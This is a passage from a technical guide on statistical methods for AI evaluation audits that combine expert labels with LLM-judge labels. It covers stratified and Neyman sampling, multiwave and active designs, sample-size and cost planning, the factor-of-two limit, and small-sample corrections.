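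Fisch, Maynez and colleagues combine the two approaches in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024). Their method, StratPPI, applies PPI++ inside each group, with a separate weight λ for the judge in each, and then averages the results in proportion to group size. This helps when the judge is more reliable on some groups than on others. Their example is a judge that can check the answer to "What is the capital of France?" but is much worse at grading advice on cooking a hamburger. A single λ would give the judge too little weight on the first kind of question and too much on the second. They prove that, for estimates of an average, StratPPI's large-sample variance is never higher than that of PPI++.

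### Neyman allocation

Some groups need more checking than others, and proportional sampling does not account for this. If experts would give nearly every answer in a group the same label, a few labels are enough to estimate the group's average.

Write Wₖ for group k's share of the collection, Sₖ for the standard deviation of expert labels inside it and nₖ for the number of labels it gets. When the subsample is a small part of the collection, the variance of the estimate is the sum of Wₖ²Sₖ²/nₖ over the groups. One more label in group k lowers this sum by Wₖ²Sₖ² / [nₖ(nₖ + 1)]. The auditor can therefore hand out labels one at a time, each to the group where it lowers the variance most. Yang, Shepherd and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators*, credit this exact procedure to Wright. Apart from rounding, it gives the allocation that Neyman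 derived:

nₖ = n × WₖSₖ / (sum of WⱼSⱼ over all groups)

If the final estimate includes a judge correction, Sₖ is the standard deviation of the residuals instead.

In the running example, the two standard deviations are 0.386 and 0.381, so Neyman allocation moves half a label from the items the judge marked as failing to those it marked as passing. This reduces the variance by less than 0.01%.

Choosing which items the experts label helps much more when failures are rare and the judge catches many of them. Suppose a judge flags 5% of a chatbot's replies as unsafe. Experts would call half of the flagged replies and 1% of the rest unsafe, so 3.45% of all replies are unsafe. The table shows four ways to use 200 expert labels. Dividing the variance per label by 200 gives the variance of the estimate.

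| Design | Flagged replies labelled | Other replies labelled | Variance per label | Simple random sample with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 10 | about 190 | 0.0333 | 200 |
| Proportional | 10 | 190 | 0.0219 | 304 |
| Neyman | 42 | 158 | 0.0143 | 466 |
| Mostly flagged | 160 | 40 | 0.0455 | 147 |

Neyman allocation gives 21% of the labels to the 5% of replies that the judge flagged, and makes the estimate as precise as one from more than twice as many randomly chosen labels. The auditor still has to use most of the labels on unflagged replies. In the last row, a team sends experts mainly flagged replies and gets a less precise estimate than if it had ignored the flags. Unflagged replies are 95% of the collection, so when only 40 of them are labelled, each failure that the judge missed and the experts find raises the estimated rate by more than two percentage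 points.

The two examples differ so much because the standard deviation of a yes/no label changes slowly with the failure rate, except when that rate is near 0% or 100%. It is 0.50 when experts fail half of the items in a group, 0.40 when they fail a fifth, and 0.10 when they fail one in a hundred. Neyman allocation therefore helps much only if there is at least one large group where experts would nearly always agree with the judge.

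Kim considers groups where judges predict human ratings unusually well or badly, such as different qualities of an empathic reply. In one example, the judge explains 80% of the variation in human ratings in one half of the collection and 30% in the other. Kim finds that this gap makes unequal sampling worthwhile, especially when the judge is reliable on most of the collection. But the gain can be small. If the ratings vary equally in both halves, the Neyman formula assigns about 65% of the labels to the second half, which lowers the variance of the estimate by only about 8% compared with an equal split.

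Mozer and colleagues found even less to gain in the essays they studied. Neyman allocation improved on proportional sampling by only 3 to 4%, even when calculated from the true residual variances, which no auditor would have in advance. They recommend proportional sampling as the default.

### Predicting where experts will disagree with the judge

An auditor has to guess each group's standard deviation before the experts label anything, and the judge's confidence is an obvious source. If a judge gives an answer a 90% chance of passing, the implied standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.30. Liu and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this, on data that people had already fully labelled.

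The researchers used three sets of human preferences between pairs of answers: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). Two models, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Qwen3.8-27B, served as judges. The researchers built eight test cases from these, two of which estimated the difference between two groups of Arena comparisons. They also used AttributedQA, in which 19 question-answering systems each answered the same 1,000 questions and people decided whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Each method could use a quarter of the human labels. The researchers compared every other method with a baseline that sampled proportionally from ten score groups and then took a plain weighted average of the human labels.

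Other methods improved little on that simple benchmark. Without the score groups, mean squared error was 7 to 62% higher on the preference data, and nearly three times as high for some question-answering systems. With the groups, even the best possible linear correction, with weights computed from all the human labels, lowered the error by only another 1.00 to 5.27%. Weights estimated from the sample often achieved none of that reduction. Flexible calibration curves did little better, although without score groups they had reduced the error by as much as 38%.

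Changing how the labels were allocated had far larger effects. Compared with proportional sampling, allocating labels by the judge's confidence reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. On the preference data, the changes ranged from a 7% reduction to a 4% increase.

In the best case, a system called RTR-2, human labels didn't vary at all in the five lowest score groups, so the method was right to take labels away from them. In the worst case, "Post + reranking", the judge's scores in the top group were almost 1, so the method cut that group from 25 labels to five. But people had approved only 77% of those answers, which made the group one of the more variable ones.

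A judge can be accurate overall and still distort the allocation in this way. When Liu and colleagues pushed the judges' probabilities towards 0 and 1, the error rose in 26 of 27 cases. Pulling the probabilities away from 0 and 1 lowered the error in 20, mostly by moving the allocation back towards proportional.

Using too many groups can also increase the error. HelpSteer3 has four kinds of task, so splitting each into ten score groups makes 40 groups. With a budget of 100 labels, 30 of those groups got only two labels each. For the Qwen judge, five groups per task gave a lower error than ten. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with five to ten groups, or fewer if labels are scarce.

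### Learning the allocation in waves

Medical researchers face the same problem when they audit health records, and many solve it by sampling in waves. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* (Lotspeich, Amorim and colleagues, 2023) describes an HIV clinic that pays more than $60,000 a year to check the records of about 4,000 patients. Larger research networks can check only some of their records.

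The researchers usually want an odds ratio, such as how strongly a confirmed diagnosis is related to successful treatment, and both facts may be wrong in the database. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 records fall into four groups according to the two recorded facts:

| Recorded outcome / exposure | Records | Best number to audit, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| No / no | 5,297 | 11 |
| No / yes | 1,130 | 114 |
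| Yes / no | 2,655 | 84 |
| Yes / yes | 918 | 191 |

The smallest group gets almost half of the audits and the largest gets 3%. This is much more uneven than most allocations for a simple pass rate, because an odds ratio depends heavily on the rarer combinations. Finding the best split requires knowing the error rates that the audit is meant to measure. Lotspeich and colleagues therefore audit in two waves. They audit 200 records first, usually in equal numbers per group, then use the results to estimate the error rates and allocate the other 200. They cite earlier work in which two waves were nearly as efficient as redesigning the study after every record, and splitting the audits evenly between the waves worked well.

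Yang and colleagues report that researchers have found two to six waves useful. Later waves can also split a group that turns out to be mixed. Yang and colleagues also consider studies that use one sample to answer several questions. The best sample for estimating an overall pass rate, for example, may be poor for estimating the effect of answer length. In their simulations, choosing the sample to minimise the sum of the estimates' variances usually worked better than dividing the budget and optimising each part for a different question.

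A small first wave can be misleading. In the unsafe-reply example, ten unflagged replies have a 90% chance of containing no failures. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, so Neyman's formula would give that group no further labels. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work by Morikawa and colleagues that found severe problems of this kind. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also takes ten items per group in its first wave, but adds half a success and half a failure to each group's counts. Zero failures in ten becomes 0.5 in 11, which gives a standard deviation of 0.21. If five of ten flagged replies fail, the full 200 labels are split between about 30 flagged replies and 170 unflagged ones, which is close to the best split.

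Liu and colleagues tested whether a first wave of labels was worth having in AI evaluation. They used a fifth of the labels for a proportional pilot, then allocated the rest according to the variation in the pilot's residuals. When they averaged all the labels in each group, this method beat the one-wave proportional benchmark for 14 of the 19 question-answering systems. But for all 19, it did worse than allocating the remaining labels by the judge's confidence. A compromise between those two allocations worked best for these systems, with a lower error than the confidence-based allocation for 17 of them. On the preference data, the compromise had a lower error than the confidence-based allocation in only one of eight cases.

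Averaging the labels from both waves also introduces a bias. If the pilot happens to find no failures in a group, that group gets few further labels and the pilot labels keep most of their weight in the average, whereas a group with several pilot failures gets many new labels, which reduce that weight. The estimated failure rate therefore tends to be too low. In these tests the bias reached 1.8 points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 75 to 91% of the time. Splitting the difference raised coverage to between 88 and 94%.

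Liu and colleagues also tried an unbiased way of combining the waves, but its intervals still contained the true value only 85 to 93% of the time. Its variance estimate was 25 to 45% too low for a typical sample, although occasional very high values made it right on average. An auditor who has to report an interval is safer fixing the allocation in advance.

More accurate estimates for individual systems did not always make it easier to identify the best one. With 100 labels per system, allocating labels by the judge's confidence picked the wrong winner 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional sampling. The judge was overconfident for some systems, including the true winner, so allocating by confidence made the winner's estimate worse even though it improved most of the others.

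### Giving each item its own probability

Selecting by group is coarse because all the answers in a group have the same chance of selection. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) instead set a selection probability πᵢ for each item, which is higher where a model is less certain. The estimate is the design-based one from the previous section, with each residual divided by πᵢ.

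If the auditor decides independently for each item whether to label it, the variance is

(1/N²)·Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)²·(1/πᵢ − 1)

For a fixed expected number of labels, this is lowest when πᵢ is proportional to the size of the residual, |Yᵢ − fᵢ|. The auditor doesn't know the residuals, so a model has to predict their sizes. For a judge that gives a pass probability s, a natural choice is √(s(1 − s)). An answer with s = 50% is then about five times as likely to reach an expert as one with s = 99%.

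Under this scheme, a single confident mistake by the judge can move the estimate substantially. Suppose an answer in the running example has an inclusion probability of 0.002. If it reaches an expert and the judge was wrong about it, it represents 500 answers and moves the estimate by five points. The number of labels is also random, and with an average π of 0.02, the auditor should expect about 170 to 230.

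Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) note in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* that poor uncertainty scores can make active sampling worse than uniform sampling. They mix the two methods, relying less on the scores when they look unreliable, so that the result is never worse than uniform sampling.

Liu and colleagues adapted this robust method to their data and found that the mixing largely works. With about 250 labels per system, it beat uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, but it beat a proportional sample from ten score groups for only four. The original active method, with a cap on the number of labels, beat the proportional sample for seven. The robust method controls only the expected number of labels, and it exceeded the intended number in about 48% of runs.

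The robust method's uncertainty score is zero for any item that the judge scores exactly 0 or 1, so such an item may have no chance of being sent to an expert. Any error the judge made on it then stays in the estimate, like the errors that both judges made in the example of disputed answers. Giving every item a minimum probability of selection above zero prevents this.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, also found that sampling by group was more reliable than giving each question its own probability. They estimated a model's performance on benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, using a smaller model's uncertainty to choose the questions. Setting a separate probability for each question did no better than uniform sampling, because the smaller model sometimes had low uncertainty on questions that were hard for the larger one.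 Using the same uncertainty to sort questions into five groups, then sampling the uncertain groups more heavily, reduced mean squared error by up to 28%.

The allocation is deliberately cautious. It adds 0.75 to every group's estimated standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 when answers are marked right or wrong. No group can therefore be sampled at much more than one and a half times the rate of another, so a group whose standard deviation was underestimated still gets a reasonable number of labels.

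### Sampling to measure agreement

Some teams want to measure how well a judge agrees with experts, not the pass rate. A sample that works well for one purpose can be misleading for the other. In the unsafe-reply example, the judge and the experts agree on half of the flagged replies and 99% of the rest, so they agree on 97% of the collection overall. In a sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies, they would agree on only 75%.

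To check its judges, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) spread its sample evenly over the judge's score levels so that experts would see enough borderline cases. The sample had 15 items from each of nine models for each type of score. According to the paper, the resulting agreement figures describe only this sample, not the benchmark's ordinary output. An auditor who records how many items each group contains can weight the labels to recover the overall figure.

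*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) chooses items specifically to estimate a judge's correlation with human scores. Several other language models first score every item, and the method computes how strongly the judge's scores correlate with theirs over the whole collection. It then draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one whose correlation is closest to that of the whole collection. People label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, the estimate's error was 18.7% lower on average than with a random subset, and the method needed 32.5% fewer human labels to match a random subset's accuracy.

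The method works if a subset that misrepresents the judge's agreement with other models also tends to misrepresent its agreement with people. Unell and colleagues acknowledge that they give up unbiasedness for a smaller typical error, which can be reasonable when the question is whether a judge is good enough to use. But keeping the best of 20 subsets changes each item's chance of selection by an amount the method doesn't record. An auditor who later wants to correct a pass rate therefore can't treat those labels as a random sample, and would need to draw a new sample with known selection probabilities.

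## How many expert labels a target precision requires

The running example uses 200 expert labels, which give a margin of ±5.4 points with the best estimators. Most auditors instead know what margin they need for a decision and have to work out how many labels to buy.

### The planning formula

Write σ² for the variance of the expert labels, which is 0.24 in the running example. Rearranging the earlier variance formula for Tenenbein's estimate separates the part of each expert label that the judge label predicts, which has variance σ²ρ², from the residual, which has variance σ²(1 − ρ²):

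Var(θ̂) ≈ σ²ρ²/N + σ²(1 − ρ²)/n

More judge labels reduce only the first term. A 95% margin of m requires a variance of V = (m/1.96)², and solving for n gives

n = σ²(1 − ρ²) / (V − σ²ρ²/N)

For a margin of ±3 points, V is 0.000234. Without a judge, the auditor needs σ²/V = 1,025 expert labels. With 10,000 labels from the example's judge, whose ρ² is 0.385, the auditor needs 656 expert labels. The table gives n for other judges and margins, with the same 60% pass rate and 10,000 judge labels.

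| ρ² | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no judge) | 369 | 1,025 | 2,305 |
| 0.2 | 298 | 837 | 1,934 |
| 0.385 | 231 | 656 | 1,556 |
| 0.5 | 188 | 540 | 1,303 |
| 0.7 | 114 | 332 | 825 |
| 0.9 | 39 | 113 | 291 |

An auditor who cannot estimate the pass rate can use σ² = 0.25, the largest value it can take, which raises these numbers by about 4%. The smallest entries may be too small, because intervals from a few dozen labels can be unreliable even when the formula gives a number that low.

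The formula treats the 10,000 answers as a sample of everything the chatbot might write. If the auditor cares only about those 10,000, a margin of ±3 points requires 593 expert labels with the judge and 930 without it.

Reliably detecting a difference takes more labels than estimating a pass rate with a margin of the same size. Suppose a system must pass at least 55% of the time and its true rate is 60%. With a margin of ±5 points, the interval will exclude 55% only about half the time. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, by Chen, Guo and Li (2026), gives the corresponding formula for power, the chance that a test detects a real difference. For 80% power, the auditor replaces 1.96 with 2.80 in the calculation of V, which increases the 231 labels in the table to 478.

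### Why more judge labels stop helping

As N grows, the first term of the variance shrinks towards zero, and n approaches (1 − ρ²) times the number needed with expert labels alone. For ±3 points in the running example, this minimum is 630 expert labels. Increasing the number of judge labels from 10,000 to a million would save only about 26 expert labels.

The same limit applies to the effective sample size, which is n multiplied by the variance from the expert labels alone and divided by the variance of the method used. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, a 2026 paper on choosing what to label, uses this ratio to score its estimators. With 200 expert labels and the example's judge, it grows like this:

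| Judge labels | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 400 | 248 |
| 1,000 | 289 |
| 2,000 | 306 |
| 10,000 | 321 |
| Unlimited | 325 |

Ten judge labels per expert label give 90% of the possible reduction in variance. In simulations with 50 expert labels, Chen, Guo and Li found that the gains levelled off at about 10 to 20 unlabelled items per labelled one.

A small collection can limit how many expert labels a model saves. Chen, Guo and Li planned a study of the shares of two types of pancreatic cell, which would need 785 expert labels without a model. A classifier based on 20 genes had a ρ² of 0.98, which would reduce the requirement to about 16 labels if unlabelled cells were plentiful. Only 500 were available, so the plan required 306 labels. Even a perfect classifier would have left 285 cells for experts to label, because the labelled and unlabelled cells together must still total 785.

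Kim derives an equivalent formula and states it in terms of n\*, the number of expert labels that would be enough on their own:

n = n\*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²·n\*/N)

In Kim's main example, n\* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 judge labels, 65 expert labels give the same precision as 200 expert labels alone. With only 400 judge labels, reaching that precision takes 93 expert labels. If the judge is weak, adding judge labels barely reduces the number of expert labels required. When n\* is 100 and ρ² is 0.1, doubling the judge labels from 200 to 400 lowers that number from 95 to 92, compared with a drop from 33 to 25 when ρ² is 0.8.

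Kim also calculates how many labels are needed in the earlier example, where ρ² is 0.8 in one half of the collection and 0.3 in the other. With 500 items in each half, matching the precision of 200 expert labels takes at least 94 labels, 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. Sampling both halves at the same rate would take about 102. Kim compares the 94-label design with one that needs 195, but the 195-label design samples the first half more than three times as heavily as the second, even though the judge is more reliable in the first half. In Kim's other cases, sampling the groups at different rates reduced the number of labels by up to 12.9% when ρ² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but by barely 2% when it was 0.6 and 0.3.

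### Finding ρ² before the audit

For pass/fail labels, an auditor can calculate ρ² from the judge's error rates and the expected pass rate:

ρ² = J²·θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

where p is the raw pass rate those figures imply. The same judge can have very different values of ρ² on different collections. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, ρ² is 0.385 when experts pass 60% of answers, 0.24 when they pass 90%, and 0.08 when they pass 5%.

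A model can therefore rank items well and still save few labels. Chen, Guo and Li tried to estimate how common melanoma was in a set of skin images where the true share was 1.8%. Their best classifier gave a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless image 83% of the time. But its ρ² was below 0.05, and it reduced the number of pathologist labels required only from 1,334 to 1,296. In a study of average blood pressure, predictions from age, sex and body measurements had a ρ² of 0.22 to 0.26 and reduced the planned sample from 187 patients to between 142 and 149.

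*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proposes ranking automatic metrics by the share of human labels they save, which is approximately ρ². The measure was developed for comparing translation systems, so ρ is the correlation between metric and human differences in scores. Squaring the correlation gives credit even to a metric that consistently gives higher scores to worse translations, because its scores still predict human ratings, though they would be useless as a substitute for them.

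### Balancing the cost of experts and judges

Suppose an expert label costs c_expert and a judge label costs c_judge. At the cheapest design for a given precision, another dollar spent on either kind of label reduces the variance by the same amount. One more expert label reduces it by σ²(1 − ρ²)/n², and one more judge label by σ²ρ²/N². Dividing each by its cost and setting the two equal gives

n/N = √[ (1 − ρ²)·c_judge / (ρ²·c_expert) ]

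With expert labels at $5, judge labels at $0.01 and the example's judge, the ratio of expert to judge labels is √(0.615 × 0.01 / (0.385 × 5)) = 0.057, or about 1 to 18. A margin of ±3 points then requires 653 expert labels and about 11,500 judge labels, which together cost about $3,380, compared with $5,125 for the same margin using expert labels alone.

The auditor doesn't need to match this ratio exactly. The plan with 10,000 judge labels and 656 expert labels costs only about $2 more. Using either 3,000 or 50,000 judge labels raises the cost by less than 9%.

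Adding a judge saves money only if its labels cost sufficiently less than expert labels. If r is the cost of a judge label divided by the cost of an expert label, the best combination of the two is cheaper than experts alone when ρ² is above 4r/(1 + r)². If an expert label costs $5 and a judge label costs $0.01, a ρ² of 0.008 is enough. If the cheaper rater costs a fifth as much as the expert, ρ² has to exceed 0.56. This explains the earlier result from Bekmetjev and colleagues, because a rater with sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 has a ρ² of at most 0.36, which is below 0.56.

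| ρ² | Judge labels per expert label, at $0.01 and $5 | Saving over experts alone, at those prices | Break-even cost of an expert label, in judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 3% | 78 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 16% | 18 |
| 0.385 | 18 | 34% | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 45% | 5.8 |
| 0.7 | 34 | 66% | 3.4 |

These figures assume that the auditor gives the judge the best weight. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, solve the same problem for a judge whose labels get full weight, as in plain PPI. Their best labelling rate is

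√[ (c_judge/c_expert) × MSE / (σ² − MSE) ]

where MSE is the mean squared difference between judge and expert labels. For a judge that the auditor has already calibrated, MSE equals σ²(1 − ρ²) and the two formulas agree. The raw verdicts in the running example have an MSE of 0.18, which calls for one expert label per 13 judge labels instead of 18.

The difference matters more for weak judges. Under the rule from Angelopoulos and colleagues, experts label everything once MSE gets close to σ². The weaker judge from earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.60, has an MSE of 0.28 when σ² is 0.24, so it would not be used under this rule. After tuning, that judge would still cut the bill by about 13% at these prices.

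The choice of estimator also affects published break-even prices. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* had eight models grade one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, giving 56 pairs of judge and graded model. It then calculated how expensive a human label had to be before the judge saved money. Only six pairs had a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 per human label, when GPT-5.5 graded Llama-3.1-8B, to $21.55. None of the 56 pairs on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, had one.

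Those results are for the Rogan–Gladen correction and assume that auditors can get the ideal mix of right and wrong answers without paying to look for them. A tuned estimator such as PPI++ would do much better with the same verdicts. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 had a sensitivity of 0.844, a specificity of 0.598 and an accuracy of 70%, which imply a ρ² of about 0.20. Compared with an audit without a judge, Rogan–Gladen would then need about four times as many expert labels, while PPI++ would need about a fifth fewer and would save money once an expert label costs more than about 18 judge labels.

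### The risk of an optimistic pilot

An auditor usually estimates ρ² from a pilot. Kim warns that the estimate may be too high if the pilot is small, if someone fitted the prediction to the same labels, or if the pilot answers don't resemble the rest. An estimate that is too high leads the auditor to buy too few expert labels.

With 50 pilot labels, the estimate of ρ² in the running example has a standard error of about 0.14. If the pilot gives 0.525 instead of 0.385, the formula gives 515 expert labels for a margin of ±3 points, but the actual margin is ±3.4. The interval is wider than planned but still valid, because the auditor computes it from the variation in the audit's own labels, not from the pilot's ρ².

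Using the same pilot to choose the judge makes the problem worse. If a team tries ten equally good prompts and keeps the one with the highest ρ² on 50 labels, its ρ² could appear to be about 0.60. A team that planned around 0.60 would collect 437 labels and get an actual margin of ±3.7 points. The 0.60 figure assumes that the ten estimates are independent. In practice, the team would test all the prompts on the same 50 answers, so the errors would be correlated and the overestimate would be smaller.

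Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value of ρ², or checking how n changes over a plausible range of values. In the example, using 0.245, which is one standard error below the true value, raises the number of labels from 656 to 794 and adds $690 at $5 per label. A larger pilot is often a better use of the money, because its labels also count towards the final estimate if the auditor draws them at random from the collection. With 200 pilot labels, the standard error of ρ² falls to 0.07.

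Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both a pilot and a substitute for one when estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena. The cheap rater was a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and the expensive rater was another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, voting ten times on each comparison. For the substitute, they took the planning values from comparisons between other models, and they sent Gemini a larger share of the comparisons on which Gemma was uncertain. Reaching a typical error of 5 points then took only about 40% of the budget that Gemini needed alone. When they instead spent the first 200 labels on a pilot to estimate the planning values, the improvement was smaller but consistent. Human experts might agree less with Gemma than Gemini did, since the researchers had trained Gemma to predict Gemini's labels.

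### The factor-of-two limit

A judge can replace most expert labels only if it is better than the model it grades, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Based on the tables, a good enough judge seems able to do this.

They show that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than tuned PPI for pass/fail labels on a random subsample, so judge labels can multiply the effective sample size by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). They then consider a model with a true score of θ and a judge that agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than θ, which means the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so any number of judge labels can at most double the effective sample size.

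The proof starts by replacing each verdict with r, the chance that an expert would pass an answer with that verdict. Expert labels vary around r with variance r(1 − r), and the average of this is the residual variance, σ²(1 − ρ²). Now imagine a rater that passes each answer at random with probability r. It disagrees with the expert with probability 2r(1 − r), so its overall disagreement rate is 2σ²(1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues show that if the original judge agreed with experts no more often than θ, neither does this imaginary rater. Its disagreement rate is therefore at least 1 − θ:

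2σ²(1 − ρ²) ≥ 1 − θ

Since σ² is θ(1 − θ), dividing both sides by 2σ² gives 1 − ρ² ≥ 1/(2θ). The effective sample size can therefore grow by a factor of at most 2θ, which is always less than two. For a model that scores 80%, the limit is 1.6.

If a judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge with half as many mistakes could at most quadruple the effective sample size. But high agreement with the experts doesn't guarantee any gain. Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right and a judge passes a random 90% of all its answers. The judge agrees with the experts 82% of the time, like the one in the running example, and its pass rate is unbiased, but its ρ² is zero, so it saves no expert labels.

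Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on models available in 2024. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, the gain in effective sample size stayed below a factor of two except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the gain from GPT-4's verdicts came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. With probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B, the gain slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge.

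### Whether the condition fits current judges

The condition compares the judge's accuracy at grading with the model's accuracy at the task. On a multiple-choice benchmark, grading is similar to answering, since a judge that can't answer a question will often fail to recognise a wrong answer. A developer testing its newest model may have no judge that is better at the task.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* provides a more recent test. For each pair of a judge and the model it grades, the paper reports a label-efficiency ratio, the number of labels that experts alone would need divided by the number needed with an ideal Rogan–Gladen design. This ratio is never less than ρ²/(1 − ρ²), so the best possible gain, 1/(1 − ρ²), is at most one plus the ratio. The ratio was above one for only six of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and for none on MMMU-Pro. No unbiased method could therefore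 have more than doubled the effective sample size of a random subsample in at least 50 pairs on MMLU-Pro and all 56 on MMMU-Pro. The highest ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 grading Llama-3.1-8B, so the gain could not have exceeded a factor of 2.45 for any pair.

In many of these pairs the judge was better than the model, so gains are often small even where the theorem's condition fails. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, while GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. The label-efficiency ratio was 0.25, so the judge could have increased the effective sample size by at most about a quarter.

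The theorem sets no useful limit for judges of human preference, because two strong models each win about half of their comparisons and a judge easily agrees with voters more often than that. But the judges in the Chatbot Arena test by Chen, Lu and colleagues were still weak. When GPT-5.2 judged comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had an estimated sensitivity of 0.82 and specificity of 0.64. With a win rate near one half, ρ² would be about 0.22, which would reduce the votes needed by roughly a fifth. Those error rates come from only about 41 votes, so the true reduction could be quite different.

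This condition is hard to avoid in safety audits because failures are rare. If a chatbot gives an unsafe reply 3% of the time, a judge has to be wrong on fewer than 3% of replies to make fewer mistakes than the chatbot. In the earlier example, 3.45% of replies were unsafe and the judge was wrong on 3.45% of all replies. The limit on the gain for a random subsample is therefore 2 × 0.9655, or 1.93, and the actual gain is 1.52.

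Neyman allocation raised the effective sample size in that example by a factor of 2.33. This exceeds the theorem's limit, which applies only to subsamples in which every item has the same chance of selection. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge this exception but doubt that it helps much with frontier models. When they treated each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, GPT-4's verdicts on the stronger Claude model never saved more than half of the labels within a subject. The share of items that experts would fail differs much more between groups sorted by the judge's verdict, as in the unsafe-reply example, than between subjects.

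Dorner and colleagues also list as exceptions tasks where grading is much easier than answering, tasks with enough data to train a specialised judge, and audits of weaker models. A judge with a reference answer to compare against may fall into the first group. The limit also applies to human raters, so if the majority vote of a crowd is less accurate than the model under test, crowd labels can't reduce the number of expert labels needed in a random subsample by more than half.

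## Very small samples, rare failures and early stopping

The planning formulas assume that the auditor has enough expert labels to estimate accurately the best weight to give the judge and the variance of the result. With 20 or 30 labels, both estimates are rough, and using the judge can be worse than ignoring it. Rare failures cause similar trouble in larger samples, because several hundred answers may contain only two or three failures.

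### Estimating the judge's weight from 20 labels

PPI++ uses the same expert labels to estimate both the pass rate and λ, the weight on the judge. With few expert labels, the error in λ can be large. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much this error worsens the pass-rate estimate in small samples, assuming unlimited judge labels. If a judge guesses at random, its best weight is zero, but the estimated weight is almost never exactly zero, so the judge adds noise.

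When labels and scores follow a normal distribution, PPI++ beats the expert labels alone only if the correlation between judge and expert exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.35 with 10 labels, 0.24 with 20 and 0.14 with 50. Cross-fitting, which here means estimating λ on one half of the labels and applying it to the other half, raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.58, 0.35 and 0.21 for the same numbers of labels.

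Mani and colleagues also give an exact formula for the variance of cross-fitted PPI++ with any kind of label. The table compares this variance with that from expert labels alone, for the running example's judge and for the weaker judge from earlier (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.60).

| Expert labels | Running example's judge | Weaker judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% lower | 9% higher |
| 20 | 27% lower | 5% lower |
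| 50 | 34% lower | 13% lower |
| Unlimited | 38% lower | 17% lower |

A decent judge therefore helps even with 20 labels, though less than the large-sample formula predicts. The reported interval is a bigger problem. Without cross-fitting, the usual variance formula subtracts the judge's estimated contribution from the variance of the expert labels, so the interval is always narrower than the one from expert labels alone, even when the estimate is less accurate. Mani and colleagues tested this on data from AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. With 20 labels, the 95% intervals without cross-fitting contained the true value 87% of the time. Cross-fitted intervals were wider and had about the same coverage as intervals from the true labels alone.

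Using the same labels twice also biases the estimate. For yes/no labels, the bias that Mani and colleagues derive simplifies to λ(2p − 1)/n, where p is the share of items that the judge marks "yes". In the running example with 20 labels, the bias is one percentage point. It can matter more when failures are rare. In the earlier unsafe-reply example, where the judge flags 5% of replies and the best λ is 0.49, the estimate from 50 randomly chosen labels would average only about 2.6%, compared with a true failure rate of 3.45%.

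### Pulling the weight towards a safer value

Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found the same weakness when estimating how often language models refuse requests. They had human labels for more than 50,000 answers from several models. For each sample size they drew 350 small labelled samples, each with 1,000 further answers that had only machine labels. Compared with using the human labels alone, PPI++ cut the average error by about 30% on some models' answers but raised it by as much as 20% on others.

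They trace the failures to the formula for λ, which divides the covariance of the two kinds of label by the variance of the machine labels. If the machine gives nearly every answer the same label, that variance is small, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the covariance. Their remedy, ridge tuning, adds a constant α to the denominator:

λ = Cov(Y, Ŷ) / (Var(Ŷ) + α)

A larger α moves the estimate closer to the one from the expert labels alone. In the running example, where the judge labels have a variance of 0.224, an α of 0.02 would lower λ by 8%. For a judge that flags 5% of replies, the variance is 0.0475 and the same α would lower λ by 30%. Eyre and Madras choose α by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out labels. Where PPI++ had done worse than the human labels alone, ridge tuning did about 10% better than the human labels. The gains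 were largest at around 20 labels and shrank as the sample grew.

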